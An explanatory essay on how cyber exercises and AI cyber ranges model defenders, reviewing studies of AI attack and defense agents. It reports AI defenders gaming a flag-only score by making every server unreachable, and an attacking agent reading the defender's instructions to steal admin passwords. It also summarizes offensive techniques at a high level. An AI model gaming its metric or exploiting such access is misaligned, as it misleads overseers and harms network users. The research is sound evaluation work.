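# Modeling the Delays and Limits of Real Defenders in AI-Assisted Cyber Exercises

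## Cyber exercises and the defender they assume

A cyber exercise is a rehearsal for a computer attack. Some participants play the attackers and others play the staff who have to notice the intrusion and stop it, while the organizers watch. The exercise usually takes place on a network built for the purpose. Armed forces have run such exercises since at least the 1990s, and many companies and public agencies now hold their own. More recently, AI researchers and government institutes have begun using the same kind of network to test how well AI models can break into systems and, less often, how well they can protect them.

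The rules of any exercise make assumptions about the defender by setting how much of the network the defender can see, how quickly a repair takes effect, how many warnings somebody reads, and who must approve a drastic step. Many exercises assume an idealized defender who sees everything, fixes things at once, examines every warning and needs nobody's permission. Security teams in hospitals, banks and city governments do not work like that, and views differ on how much this matters.

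### The main formats

The cheapest format is the tabletop exercise, in which staff sit in a classroom while a facilitator presents an emergency and asks what each of them would do. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006), in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress that it involves only discussion, and nobody deploys equipment. It is good at exposing gaps in a plan, such as a decision that two managers each think is the other's to make. In the next format up, which they call a functional exercise, staff carry out their actual duties in a simulated setting.

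A live exercise is a functional exercise with a real opponent at a keyboard. It runs on a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines for practicing or testing attack and defense. The best-known example is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn holds every year. In the 2026 edition, more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, in 16 teams, had two days to protect the power grid, 5G network and satellite systems of an invented country against about 8,000 attacks (CCDCOE, *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). The teams also had to handle legal questions, public communications and forensic work.

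An attack/defense contest is a smaller, faster exercise, a timed match in which each side defends its own machine while attacking an identical one. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used a commercial version with AI agents on both sides and 15-minute matches. Each team starts with the root password to its own machine, which gives it complete control, and only the network address of its opponent's. Capturing "flags", strings of text hidden on the opponent's machine, earns up to 300 points. Keeping its own services running earns a team up to 200 more, and it loses some of these if it breaks a service while trying to secure it. This last rule, called availability scoring, is one of the few ways a short contest imposes a penalty that real defenders know well. Matches in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), another contest between AI models, last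 20 minutes.

The newest format is a full cyber range in which AI agents play one side or both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds ranges for an AI attacker working alone. It used to rely on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player proves a break-in by finding hidden text, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that those puzzles lack realism and represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of the ranges that replaced them, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines that no one defends. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

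A newer AISI range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in. Its machines run automatic protection software, but Zorz (2026) noted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that there is still no security staff, human or AI, to respond to what the software finds.

Other researchers have included defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first ran an AI attacker against an undefended range, then repeated the attack with AI defenders working on the same machines. They tried three arrangements on one of their platforms: a single defender on a machine on a critical network path, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender with root access to all the machines, which could apply new security settings to them in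 parallel. Few human security chiefs have had that much direct control. Commercial ranges of this type also exist. SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025) describes the launch of one that tests AI agents and human operators side by side.

These formats serve different purposes, which determine how realistic they need to be. A tabletop tests a plan, so a believable story is enough. Locked Shields trains people. Packing 8,000 attacks into two days is very unlike an ordinary week in a security team, but it gives participants a lot of practice, much as a flight simulator does when the instructor fails both engines in one afternoon. Measuring AI capability is the most demanding purpose, because people will want to apply the result to real networks. An empty network may be enough to test whether one model attacks better than another, but whether a model could get through a particular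 hospital's defenses depends on how that hospital's staff behave, including how slowly they respond.

### One intrusion from the defender's side

In this invented example, a hospital group's doctors log in from home through a gateway, a machine at the edge of the network that checks passwords and lets staff in. Each step in the example is ordinary.

On a Tuesday, the gateway's manufacturer discloses a flaw: a specially formed request skips the password check. With luck, it publishes a patch (a change to the installed software that corrects the problem) the same day. An idealized defender has the patch and knows exactly which machines need it. The hospital group may not know, because it took over two clinics last year and nobody is sure what hardware came with them. There may also be no patch. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, another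 NIST publication, that a fix can arrive days, weeks or months after the announcement, or never, if the vendor has stopped supporting the product. Meanwhile, the danger has usually increased, since public knowledge of a flaw helps attackers as much as it helps owners.

Someone then has to install the fix. In an attack/defense contest this means typing a command, and the repair takes effect as soon as the command finishes. Hospital staff have to prepare the patch, deploy it, verify that it was installed, and monitor that it stays in place. Before that, they may have to test it, update other software that connects to the gateway, wait for a scheduled outage, or install other patches first. Souppaya and Scarfone also describe a standing disagreement between security staff and the people who run the business, who may see patching as a source of downtime, with a risk of more if it goes wrong.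 Their concern is reasonable, because a gateway that fails at eight in the morning keeps doctors from their patients' records. The time from a fix becoming available to its running on a given system is the patch latency. The hospital could shorten its exposure by switching off the vulnerable feature or putting a firewall in front of it, though this may also lock someone out.

On Thursday night, with the patch still in testing, an attacker comes through the gateway and starts exploring. Whether the hospital can notice depends on its telemetry, the logs and sensor data that show defenders what is happening. Much of it comes from endpoint detection, software on each laptop and server that records what programs do and reports, or sometimes blocks, behavior that looks hostile. When telemetry matches a suspicious pattern, the system raises an alert, an automatic notice for staff to review.

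The idealized defender has sensors on every machine and complete, easily accessible evidence. The hospital may have no sensors on the gateway, because such devices often cannot run endpoint software, and it may have deleted the relevant logs last week to save storage. Dulaunoy (2017), drawing on experience designing and playing exercises, wrote in *Cybersecurity Exercises and The Reality* that much of the evidence in them is synthetic and that they often leave out the work of collecting it. In real incidents, he noted, investigators work from partial evidence and sometimes never reach a full explanation.

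Suppose an alert does go off, on a file server that the attacker reached from the gateway. It goes to the security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors and investigates alerts and starts the response. An AI defender can interpret the alert easily on a range with no real users, because hardly anything happens there apart from the exercise and an odd login is probably the attacker's. The hospital's analyst, at two in the morning, has a screen full of alerts, most of them from backup jobs, software updates and a radiologist who is traveling. This one looks like an administrator doing maintenance, and the analyst has to wake the administrator to find out.

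The final step is containment, which means stopping an intrusion from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. In a contest, a defender with root access can do this in seconds without having to ask anyone. At the hospital, isolating the file server would cut two wards off from their medication lists. The analyst can do it technically but lacks the authority, and calls a duty manager, who wants to speak to a clinician. The wait between deciding on a defensive action and being allowed to carry it out is the approval delay. It does not necessarily mean anyone is at fault, because the hospital has good reasons not to let a night-shift analyst cut off systems that wards depend on without approval.

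These waits add up in the attacker's favor from the moment of entry. If the alert sits in the queue for four hours, the examination takes one and the approval takes three, the attacker has eight undisturbed hours after the first warning, the length of 32 contest matches. That delay might be harmless if the attacker needs a week to find anything valuable, but one that works through the night without a pause could finish the entire attack in that time.

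Defender friction is anything that makes a real defender slower, less informed or less free to act than the exercise rules assume. What counts as friction therefore depends on the rules. If the rules already make defenders wait for a manager's signature, for example, that wait doesn't count.

### Why organizers simplify

Exercise designers mostly know about these delays, and many have worked in security teams. They leave them out for practical reasons, most obviously a lack of time. Max Smeets and Brita Achberger observed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises* that military exercises hardly ever run longer than a few days, whereas in a real operation many months can pass between when an intruder installs a back door and when they use it. A three-week patch delay does not fit into a two-day event, so organizers who want to include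 one have to script it, either by declaring that three weeks have passed or by forbidding the defenders to patch certain machines.

Realism is also expensive. A believable network needs servers, fake employees who send fake email, and people to maintain it all. Smeets and Achberger mention, as an extreme case, a US Department of Defense plan for a global cyber training environment at an expected cost of roughly $1 billion. Each added detail raises the cost, and Dobson, Podnar and colleagues (2017) treat this trade-off between realism and cost as a basic fact of exercise design in *R-EACTR*, a framework for designing realistic exercises. Friction is expensive to simulate because a convincing duty manager has to be played by a person who stays available to answer the phone.

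For anyone measuring AI, repeatability may matter more than either. AISI gave its models ten runs each on the 20-machine range because an AI agent behaves differently from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence. Ten runs against a human SOC would take ten shifts, and by the third the analysts would know the scenario. Their alertness would also vary from night to night, so the analysts might be the cause of an apparent difference between two models. An empty range, or one with a scripted defender, removes that source of variation.

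Scoring has the same effect, because a contest that ends with a winning team, as Locked Shields does, favors whatever the organizers can count. Early editions offered extra points for cooperating with other teams, but cooperation proved hard to measure meaningfully and hard to reconcile with the competition. A sensible decision to wait for more evidence would be at least as hard to score. Dulaunoy also complained that organizers simplify threats so that politicians and senior managers can follow them.

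The last simplification is nearly unavoidable, because people who join an exercise know that an attack is coming, and often when. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, training and familiarization for this year's Locked Shields ran from 13 to 21 April, and the exercise itself followed on 22 and 23 April. A team with that much notice has had days to prepare, has its best people awake, and treats anything strange as hostile, whereas the hospital's analyst had no reason to expect an attack that Thursday.

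There are good practical reasons for simplifying the defender, but people disagree about how much the simplifications distort the results. Some argue that exercises make defenders too strong, so a defense that holds on the range may fail in an office. Others argue that many tests of AI attackers make defenders too weak, because nobody is trying to stop the attacker. A third view is that designers should leave out human delays, at least when they want to know what a technology can do rather than how one organization uses it. The first two views can both be right because they are largely about different exercises. The AI defender with root access to every machine and the AISI network with no defender are both in use in 2026.

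## The case that exercises make defenders too strong

Critics who think exercises make defenders too strong argue that human staff often couldn't have stopped the attacks that AI defenders stopped, because the AI defenders had access, information and time that a working team would have to request or do without. The argument also applies to human exercises, but it is easiest to check in AI-versus-AI studies, because the researchers publish what each side received.

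Three such studies appeared between October 2025 and June 2026. Largely the same people wrote them, many of them at Alias Robotics, which makes one of the defending models and the software that ran both sides' agents. The studies are therefore not three independent confirmations, but they give enough detail for a reader to redo the calculations, and their lists of limitations contain some of the best evidence against idealized defenders.

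### Patching a machine and keeping it running

In 2025, Balassone and colleagues ran an attack/defense contest of 23 15-minute matches between two teams, for a total of 46 team deployments. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent patched at least one vulnerability in 25 of the 46 deployments (54.3%), while the attacking agent got into the opposing machine in 13 (28.3%). If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. On these figures, AI looks considerably better at defense than at attack.

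The researchers then tightened the definition of a successful defense. When they counted only teams that patched something and kept their services running for the whole match, the rate fell to 23.9%, because 14 of the 25 patching teams had lost some uptime. When they also required that no intruder got in, the rate fell to 15.2%, which includes cases in which the attacker never found the hole.

| Outcome | Deployments (of 46) | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
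|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains access | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3% to 42.5% |
| Defender patches a vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2% to 67.8% |
| Defender patches and services stay up | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9% to 37.9% |
| Defender patches, services stay up, no intruder gets in | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6% to 28.2% |

The defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the vulnerability, such as those for remote login, which lost them availability points. In one match, both teams found and patched a flaw and neither attacker got in, so the team whose services had failed less won by 50 to 0, out of a possible 200 points for availability.

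The contest imposed only one of the limits that real defenders face, the need to keep services running, and that eliminated more than half of the apparent successes. The defenders still had the root password from the start, their repairs took effect immediately, and nobody could refuse them. Anyone who thinks exercises make defenders too strong would reasonably expect the success rate to fall further if the rules added slow patching or approvals, but the study didn't test this.

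The format also limited the attackers. Fifteen minutes was often too short for the later stages of an intrusion, and only one team in 46 took full control of its opponent's machine. People also had to help some attacking agents work around a fault in how the software opened remote connections. A defender can look strong in such an exercise because the attacker runs out of time, while a real intruder can come back the next day.

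Balassone and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the stricter figures. The differences between attack and defense were no longer statistically significant, and they described this as "near-parity under pressure". The data can't support that, because the confidence intervals for the gap between attack and defense (roughly, the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well) are wide. When services had to stay up, attackers were 4.3 percentage points ahead, with an interval from 13.6 points behind to 22.3 points ahead. When no intrusion was allowed, they were 13.0 points ahead, with an interval from 3.6 points behind to 29.7 points ahead, so nearly all of that interval is on the attackers' side.

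"No significant difference" means only that the experiment could not rule out a gap of zero, and this one could not rule out a gap of 20 points either. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a true difference between 28.3% and 15.2% four times out of five takes about 155 deployments on each side, more than three times as many as the contest had. To show parity, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as equal, say five points, and collect enough data for the entire confidence interval to fall within that margin.

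The two rates also measure different things. A defender succeeded by closing one vulnerability and an attacker by finding any that was still open, so both could succeed on the same machine in the same match. Nobody outside the contest platform had a list of each machine's vulnerabilities, so the researchers couldn't tell how many a defender had missed. They kept conditions equal on both sides to compare the difficulty of the two jobs, but they too want future test beds to add "realistic deployment frictions" such as staged patching.

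### Winning by making the network unreachable

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave defenders a larger area to protect and, in some runs, far more power over it. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model, and each session in the open-source part of the study lasted an hour. The researchers used one network of 6 machines and one of 30. On each, they ran the attack first with no defender, then against a single defender at a chokepoint the attacker seemed likely to pass through, against a separate defender on every machine, and against one defender with root access to all the machines.

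The chokepoint defense achieved little. On the small network, the defender secured one of the two web servers, but the attacker got in through the other, which had the same flaw, and used stolen keys and a default password to take over all four databases. The large network had ten identical web servers, so securing one made little difference. The two more ambitious arrangements stopped the attacker completely on both networks. On the large network, the defender with root access everywhere did this for $1.31 in model fees.

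The table shows the runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 also played the defender. The published score is the share of all flags that the attacker failed to capture. The last column instead compares each run with the undefended one.

| Network | Defender | Flags captured | Published defense score | Reduction from undefended run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 | – | – |
| 6 machines | One, on a web server | 4 of 6 | 33% | 33% |
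| 6 machines | One on every machine | 0 of 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 machines | One with root access to all | 0 of 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 | – | – |
| 30 machines | One, on a web server | 18 of 30 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 machines | One, on a database server | 20 of 30 | 33% | 0% |
| 30 machines | One, on an employee's machine | 21 of 30 | 30% | −5% |
| 30 machines | One on every machine | 0 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
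| 30 machines | One with root access to all | 0 of 30 | 100% | 100% |

The defenders got perfect scores on the large network by setting the firewall on every machine to drop incoming traffic by default, before the attacker had gained a lasting foothold. This made every server unreachable, so the attacker captured nothing, but customers and employees couldn't have connected either.

The researchers' sample instructions for a defender on this platform include an order, partly in capitals, to keep services available and not break them. But the score counted only captured flags, so defenders lost no points for disconnecting systems. The availability scoring in the 15-minute contest would have penalized the same tactic heavily. Disconnecting systems can be the right decision in an emergency, when someone has weighed the damage from the intrusion against the damage from the outage. These defenders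 had no reason to make that comparison, so their score of 100% is little evidence that they could protect a network that people were using.

The scores for the weaker defenses are also too high. On the large network, the undefended attacker captured 20 flags and missed 10 because it never found the connection to the database servers. When the researchers put a defender on one of those databases, the attacker again captured 20 flags and never came near the defender. That defender's published score is 33%, all of it for flags the attacker had also missed without a defender. The defender on an employee's machine received 30% for a run in which the attacker did slightly better than it had with no defender.

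The 40% for guarding a web server resulted from a mistake. The defender set the firewall to refuse all connections before listing any exceptions, which locked the defender out. This also cut off the attacker's route through that server to an employee's machine, which accounts for the two flags saved. Differences of one or two flags may also be due to chance, since AI agents vary from run to run, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that judging defenders properly takes more than single runs.

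### Maps, passwords and a 30-minute head start

The same study also used two ranges that a company builds for military and government exercises. One represents the office network of a technology business, with about 20 machines. The other, a military intelligence scenario, has about 15 machines divided between a hospital group and a government agency. Here the defender started with documentation of the entire network, administrator passwords for every machine, access to the monitoring system and 30 minutes alone before the attack. The attacker received a few network addresses. The defender needed no one's approval to act.

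The researchers also protected the defender from the attacker. Attacking agents that couldn't reach their targets sometimes attacked the defender's machine instead. In one run the two agents shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, found the administrator passwords in them, and used them to bypass all the defender's work. The researchers then moved the agents onto separate machines and declared the defender's machine off limits. They could hardly have continued the experiment otherwise, but real intruders are free to go after an administrator's laptop for what it contains.

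Even with these advantages, the defender lost the office network. But it slowed the attacker, which took twelve hours instead of about four, and reduced the number of machines the attacker controlled from 11 to 6. On the military network, the defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes, shut it out 16 minutes later and lost nothing.

That second result looks better than it is when compared with the 16 machines the undefended attacker eventually took, because the attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take them. The defended run lasted just under seven hours, and the researchers stopped it only when the attacker had stopped making progress. In the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, the attacker took only three machines, all firewalls. So the defender probably prevented a modest loss in the time available.

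A repeat with a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, is a clearer case of undeserved credit. On the military network, this defender installed its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls, and it monitored a part of the network that was not under attack. It never detected the attacker, but the attacker still took no machines. The paper attributes this mainly to precautions already in place, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. On the office network, the same model disabled password logins on its own machine without first installing the key it would need to log in instead. That locked it out from the fourth hour on, and the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

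The attackers were also easy to notice. Their instructions were to be patient and take no more than one or two machines per day, but they scanned the network and guessed passwords at high speed. On the military range, this set off 4,157 alerts in the 32 minutes before the defender reacted. A careful human intruder with a stolen password might have set off very few. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that their evaluation "likely overestimates defender detection effectiveness".

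### Twenty runs with imitated hacking groups

In June 2026 the team used the same two ranges again for *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), this time instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five well-known state-backed hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time.) The study was mainly about whether investigators could still tell such groups apart, but every run also had an AI defender with the usual half-hour head start. With five groups, two ranges and two defending models, there were 20 runs.

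The attackers won all ten runs on the office network, taking between 2 and 12 machines. The paper reports that all ten runs on the military network ended in a successful defense or a stalemate.

The split is a little less tidy than that, because two runs fit neither of the researchers' definitions. The researchers defined a compromise as control of the network's central account system or of at least three machines, and a successful defense as one in which the attacker got no further than one machine. In one run on the office network, the attacker held only two firewalls, but the researchers recorded a compromise. In one run on the military network, the attacker also took two machines, but the researchers recorded a defense. The attacker in the military run broke through only after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers call the result marginal in a footnote. Without those two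 runs, the pattern is nine to nine, which is still striking.

A defeat under generous rules is in one way more informative than a win, even though the ten defeats seem at first to count against the idea that exercises make defenders too strong. If a defender with full access and a head start loses, an equally skilled defender with fewer advantages would almost certainly have lost too, whereas a win may depend on the advantages. This comparison assumes equal skill, and these defenders made elementary mistakes that an experienced team might have avoided.

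The worst problem was default passwords left on the security tools. In eight of the ten runs on the office network, the attacker used one to take over Velociraptor, the defender's most powerful tool, which administrators use to investigate and run commands on every machine they manage. According to Balassone and colleagues, changing those passwords beforehand was the most useful thing any defender did in the 20 runs.

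How quickly defenders detected the attacker, by comparison, barely affected the outcome. The fastest defender noticed the attacker after about eight minutes and lost all 12 machines. Another defender, on the military network, noticed nothing during more than 80,000 password guesses and lost no machines.

If the most valuable work happens before the attack begins, the 30-minute head start gives defenders a large advantage. *Synthetic APTs* presents it as realistic in the methods section, since security teams have access to their networks before intruders arrive. But the paper calls it "a best-case defensive posture" in the limitations section and acknowledges that the study did not test an attacker who was already inside. The second description seems more accurate, because real teams have months before an attack but spend them on other work and don't know when the attack will start.

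The paper's main explanation for the split is network layout. The military range has internal barriers, while an attacker who enters the office network can move around quite freely. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a good layout can make up for a weak defender. But the experiments compare only two networks, with ten runs on each, and the networks also differ in how many default passwords they contain, so the results can't separate the effect of layout from that of passwords.

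Some of the defenders' worst mistakes suggest that removing friction does not always make a defender stronger. One defender ran a script to secure the office workstations and left a readable password in a temporary folder, where the attacker found and used it. Others locked themselves out or opened connections that the attacker then exploited. In many organizations, a colleague would have to review such a script before it ran on every workstation, which would take time but might also have caught the password.

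### How well real defenders know their networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues answer the complaint about maps and passwords by arguing that the imbalance is realistic, because defenders know their own infrastructure while attackers have to discover it. This is correct in general. A company's administrators do have diagrams, passwords and monitoring tools, and an exercise that made them start from nothing would make defenders unrealistically weak. On the open-source platform, the defenders' instructions also included a plain statement that they did not know which flaws the attacker would exploit.

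The argument does less to justify how much information these defenders received. Their information was complete and up to date for every machine. The hospital group in the earlier example had just taken over two clinics and couldn't have compiled that information. The study includes no evidence on how common this is among real organizations.

An administrator may know exactly which server is vulnerable and still need permission to change it or have to wait for a scheduled outage, so a realistic map of the network doesn't make instant root access realistic. The defenders also knew from their instructions that an attack was about to start, which no network map would have shown them, and they had no other work to do.

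In the study's own results, knowledge does not seem to have been the deciding factor. On the office network, the Opus defender changed every password in the central account system, which should have locked the attacker out. But it left the factory password on the monitoring system, which it also had access to. The attacker logged in there, found the defender's password-changing commands in the records, and read the new administrator password from them. After comparing their two defending models, the researchers conclude that full information does not make up for poor judgment. This somewhat weakens the complaint about the maps, since a map helps less when the defender uses it badly. It does not weaken the complaint about root access and freedom from approval, which the perfect scores on the 30-machine network depended on.

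*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) provides a little evidence on how defenders perform with less information and fewer permitted actions. It gave AI defenders a restricted selection of telemetry and a fixed list of actions. Software between the model and the network rejected any request that was not on the list or did not follow the required format. The defenders faced an attack inspired by the ransomware group DarkSide in 18 trials on a small company network. They blocked the attacker's traffic and contained the attack in 13 trials. In four others, the software rejected the defender's report because of its format, and in one the defender chose to do nothing.

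So a defender can succeed without root access to everything, at least against one type of attack on a small network. The trials restricted what the defender could see and do, but its permitted actions took effect without waiting for a person's approval.

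## The case that AI attack tests make defenders too weak

The opposite complaint is about tests in which nobody defends the network against the AI attacker. Nobody reads the alerts, resets a stolen password or disconnects a server, so the attacker fails only if the technical work is too hard for it. Critics argue that taking over a test network in these conditions doesn't show that a model could take over a company, because many companies employ people to interrupt such attacks. They don't dispute that the models are good at breaking in.

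AISI builds the best-known ranges of this type, and it has been quite open that the complaint applies to its own work.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's undefended corporate network of about 20 machines. For a long time, no model finished the 32-step attack on it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and reports a best run of 22 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text AI companies use to measure usage), average progress rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 over that period.

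In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps overall, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10.

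AISI said its ranges lacked three things that real networks often have: active defenders, defensive tooling, and penalties for actions that would set off alerts. Mythos Preview also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The missing penalty for setting off alerts may matter more than it seems to. The earlier AISI paper found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off and no special skill needed from the person running the model. A larger budget costs only money on an unwatched network, but when defenders are watching, every additional scan or password guess may set off another alert, as thousands did in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

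But a test that doesn't penalize the attacker for setting off alerts also gives it no reason to avoid them. Mythos Preview might have managed the same attack with far fewer alerts if they had counted against it, so the test may understate the attacker's skill as well as the defender's.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy, whose results it published on December 1, 2026, partly fulfils that plan. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

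Zorz lists some of the network's protections. It has three separate central account systems, for the office, management and research, so an attacker who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The machines sign or encrypt internal traffic and run endpoint protection.

The attacker began on a machine loaded with standard hacking tools, with no internet access and no account on the company's network. It had to obtain the password hash of the research network's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows will often accept in place of the password itself. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints about how to reach it.

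| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models are OpenAI's. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. The figures in most headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

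The two successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than only trying known techniques in turn. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, and it makes the result impressive as a test of attacking skill. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also informative, because a model that can't take over an unmonitored network is unlikely to do better when a security team is watching. However, AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have let it succeed.

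Several conditions made the network easier to attack than its design suggests, the most serious being a setup error in the range's router. The error let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services and the servers that manage accounts without first breaking into an outward-facing machine, though they still had no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. Professional testers often start there on purpose to save time, but here the error removed a stage at which the defenses might have stopped or exposed the attacker. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately.

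AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets from intruders, because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines. The range's software had no updates from September 2026 or later, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the second week of November. AISI tested all the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which matters for judging what the public could do with them but not for judging the defenses.

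Other differences from a real company could help either side. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, forgotten old equipment or real users, so the attacker had less to search through but also nobody to trick into revealing a password. AISI thinks the models can do more than they showed and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is compatible with the complaint about missing defenders, because a model may have abilities that the range didn't test and still lose to a competent security team.

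### What an unwatched network can test

Zero Energy tested prevention, meaning the measures that make an attacker's next step harder, such as passwords, encryption and barriers between parts of a network. Thesis9 points out that, with no security team to respond, the test can't show whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage on a live network.

Much of the value of prevention lies in delay, and delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Suppose that an attacker needs a time P to get from its first detectable action to its goal. The defenders need a time D to recognize the attack and a further time R to contain it. They win if

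D + R < P.

With nobody watching, D has no upper limit, and the attacker wins whether P is five hours or five weeks, as long as its budget lasts. The success rate on such a range therefore measures whether the attacker can succeed at all, but not how long it takes, which a security team also needs to know.

Zero Energy's published times can be roughly compared with the earlier hospital example, where D + R was eight hours. If the first alert had come at the start of the attack, the hospital would have contained a median GPT-6.2 Astra run more than seven hours before it finished, and a median GPT-6 Astra run more than 34 hours before. The fastest run would have finished almost three hours before anyone isolated a machine. An alert ten hours into the median GPT-6.2 Astra run would also have come too late.

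These numbers are crude. The router error probably shortened the attack, and a model trying to avoid notice would probably take longer. The numbers also depend on the first alert being something an analyst would recognize as serious. Still, although the two Astra models have identical success rates on the range, one would be much more dangerous than the other to a security team with an eight-hour delay.

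Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argued in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that automated attacks have been normal for decades and that well-known preventive measures stop even the fastest ones without AI. On this view, testing prevention matters most, and leaving out an incident response team is a minor flaw.

The argument works well for attacks that spread quickly by familiar methods, but less well for Zero Energy. That network followed many standard defensive practices, and the models got through by devising new techniques. Credential Guard was off and the router was misconfigured, so the result doesn't prove that good prevention fails against such models, but it makes relying on prevention alone look riskier than it did in the spring.

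### What defenders can do on their own network

Neither range let the responding team use some of its advantages, such as knowing what normal activity looks like. Staff know, for example, that the accounts department never logs in to the research servers, and that the burst of traffic at two every morning is the backup. An intruder has to guess at these habits, and a wrong guess can expose it even when it has a valid password. A range without real users has no such habits, so an attacker can't give itself away by breaking them, although it also has no ordinary user activity to hide in.

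Defenders can also set decoys, such as a fake administrator account or a server with no real purpose. Nobody has a legitimate reason to access one, so an alert from a decoy is much easier to judge than an odd login on a busy file server. Decoys might work particularly well against an attacker that learns by experiment, as the Astra models did, because a planted password that leads to a worthless machine wastes the attacker's time and misleads it about the network. This is an inference from how decoys work, and a capable model may learn to recognize them.

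Defenders can also cut off an attacker's access. A long attack depends on the attacker keeping the access it has gained, and a defender who resets a password or isolates a machine can undo hours of work. Even a small chance of ejecting the attacker at each step adds up over many steps. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching and ejecting an attacker at each of 32 steps, independently, the attacker would finish only 19% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 32 times). At 1% per step, it would finish 72% of the time.

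The steps in a real attack aren't independent, and some are much easier to detect than others. The attacker can also try again. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, five attempts cost about $840, which is little to pay for control of a company's research network. A second attempt on the same company would face defenders who were alert and might have fixed the vulnerability, but a criminal who doesn't mind which company they break into could move on to another.

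Having a security team doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recently sent red teams, testers who behave like real intruders, against two organizations that run critical infrastructure. At both, the testers gained domain-level control, meaning control over the system that manages accounts and machines. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that one SOC detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other noticed nothing. Two organizations are too few to give an average, but the second shows that a network with a security team can offer an attacker as little active resistance as an AISI range.

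### How both complaints can be right

The two complaints concern different tests. In one, the attacker won 12 times out of 12, and in the other, the defender got a perfect score. These results don't contradict each other, because each is accurate under the rules of its own test. The errors don't cancel out, because the tests used different models on different networks.

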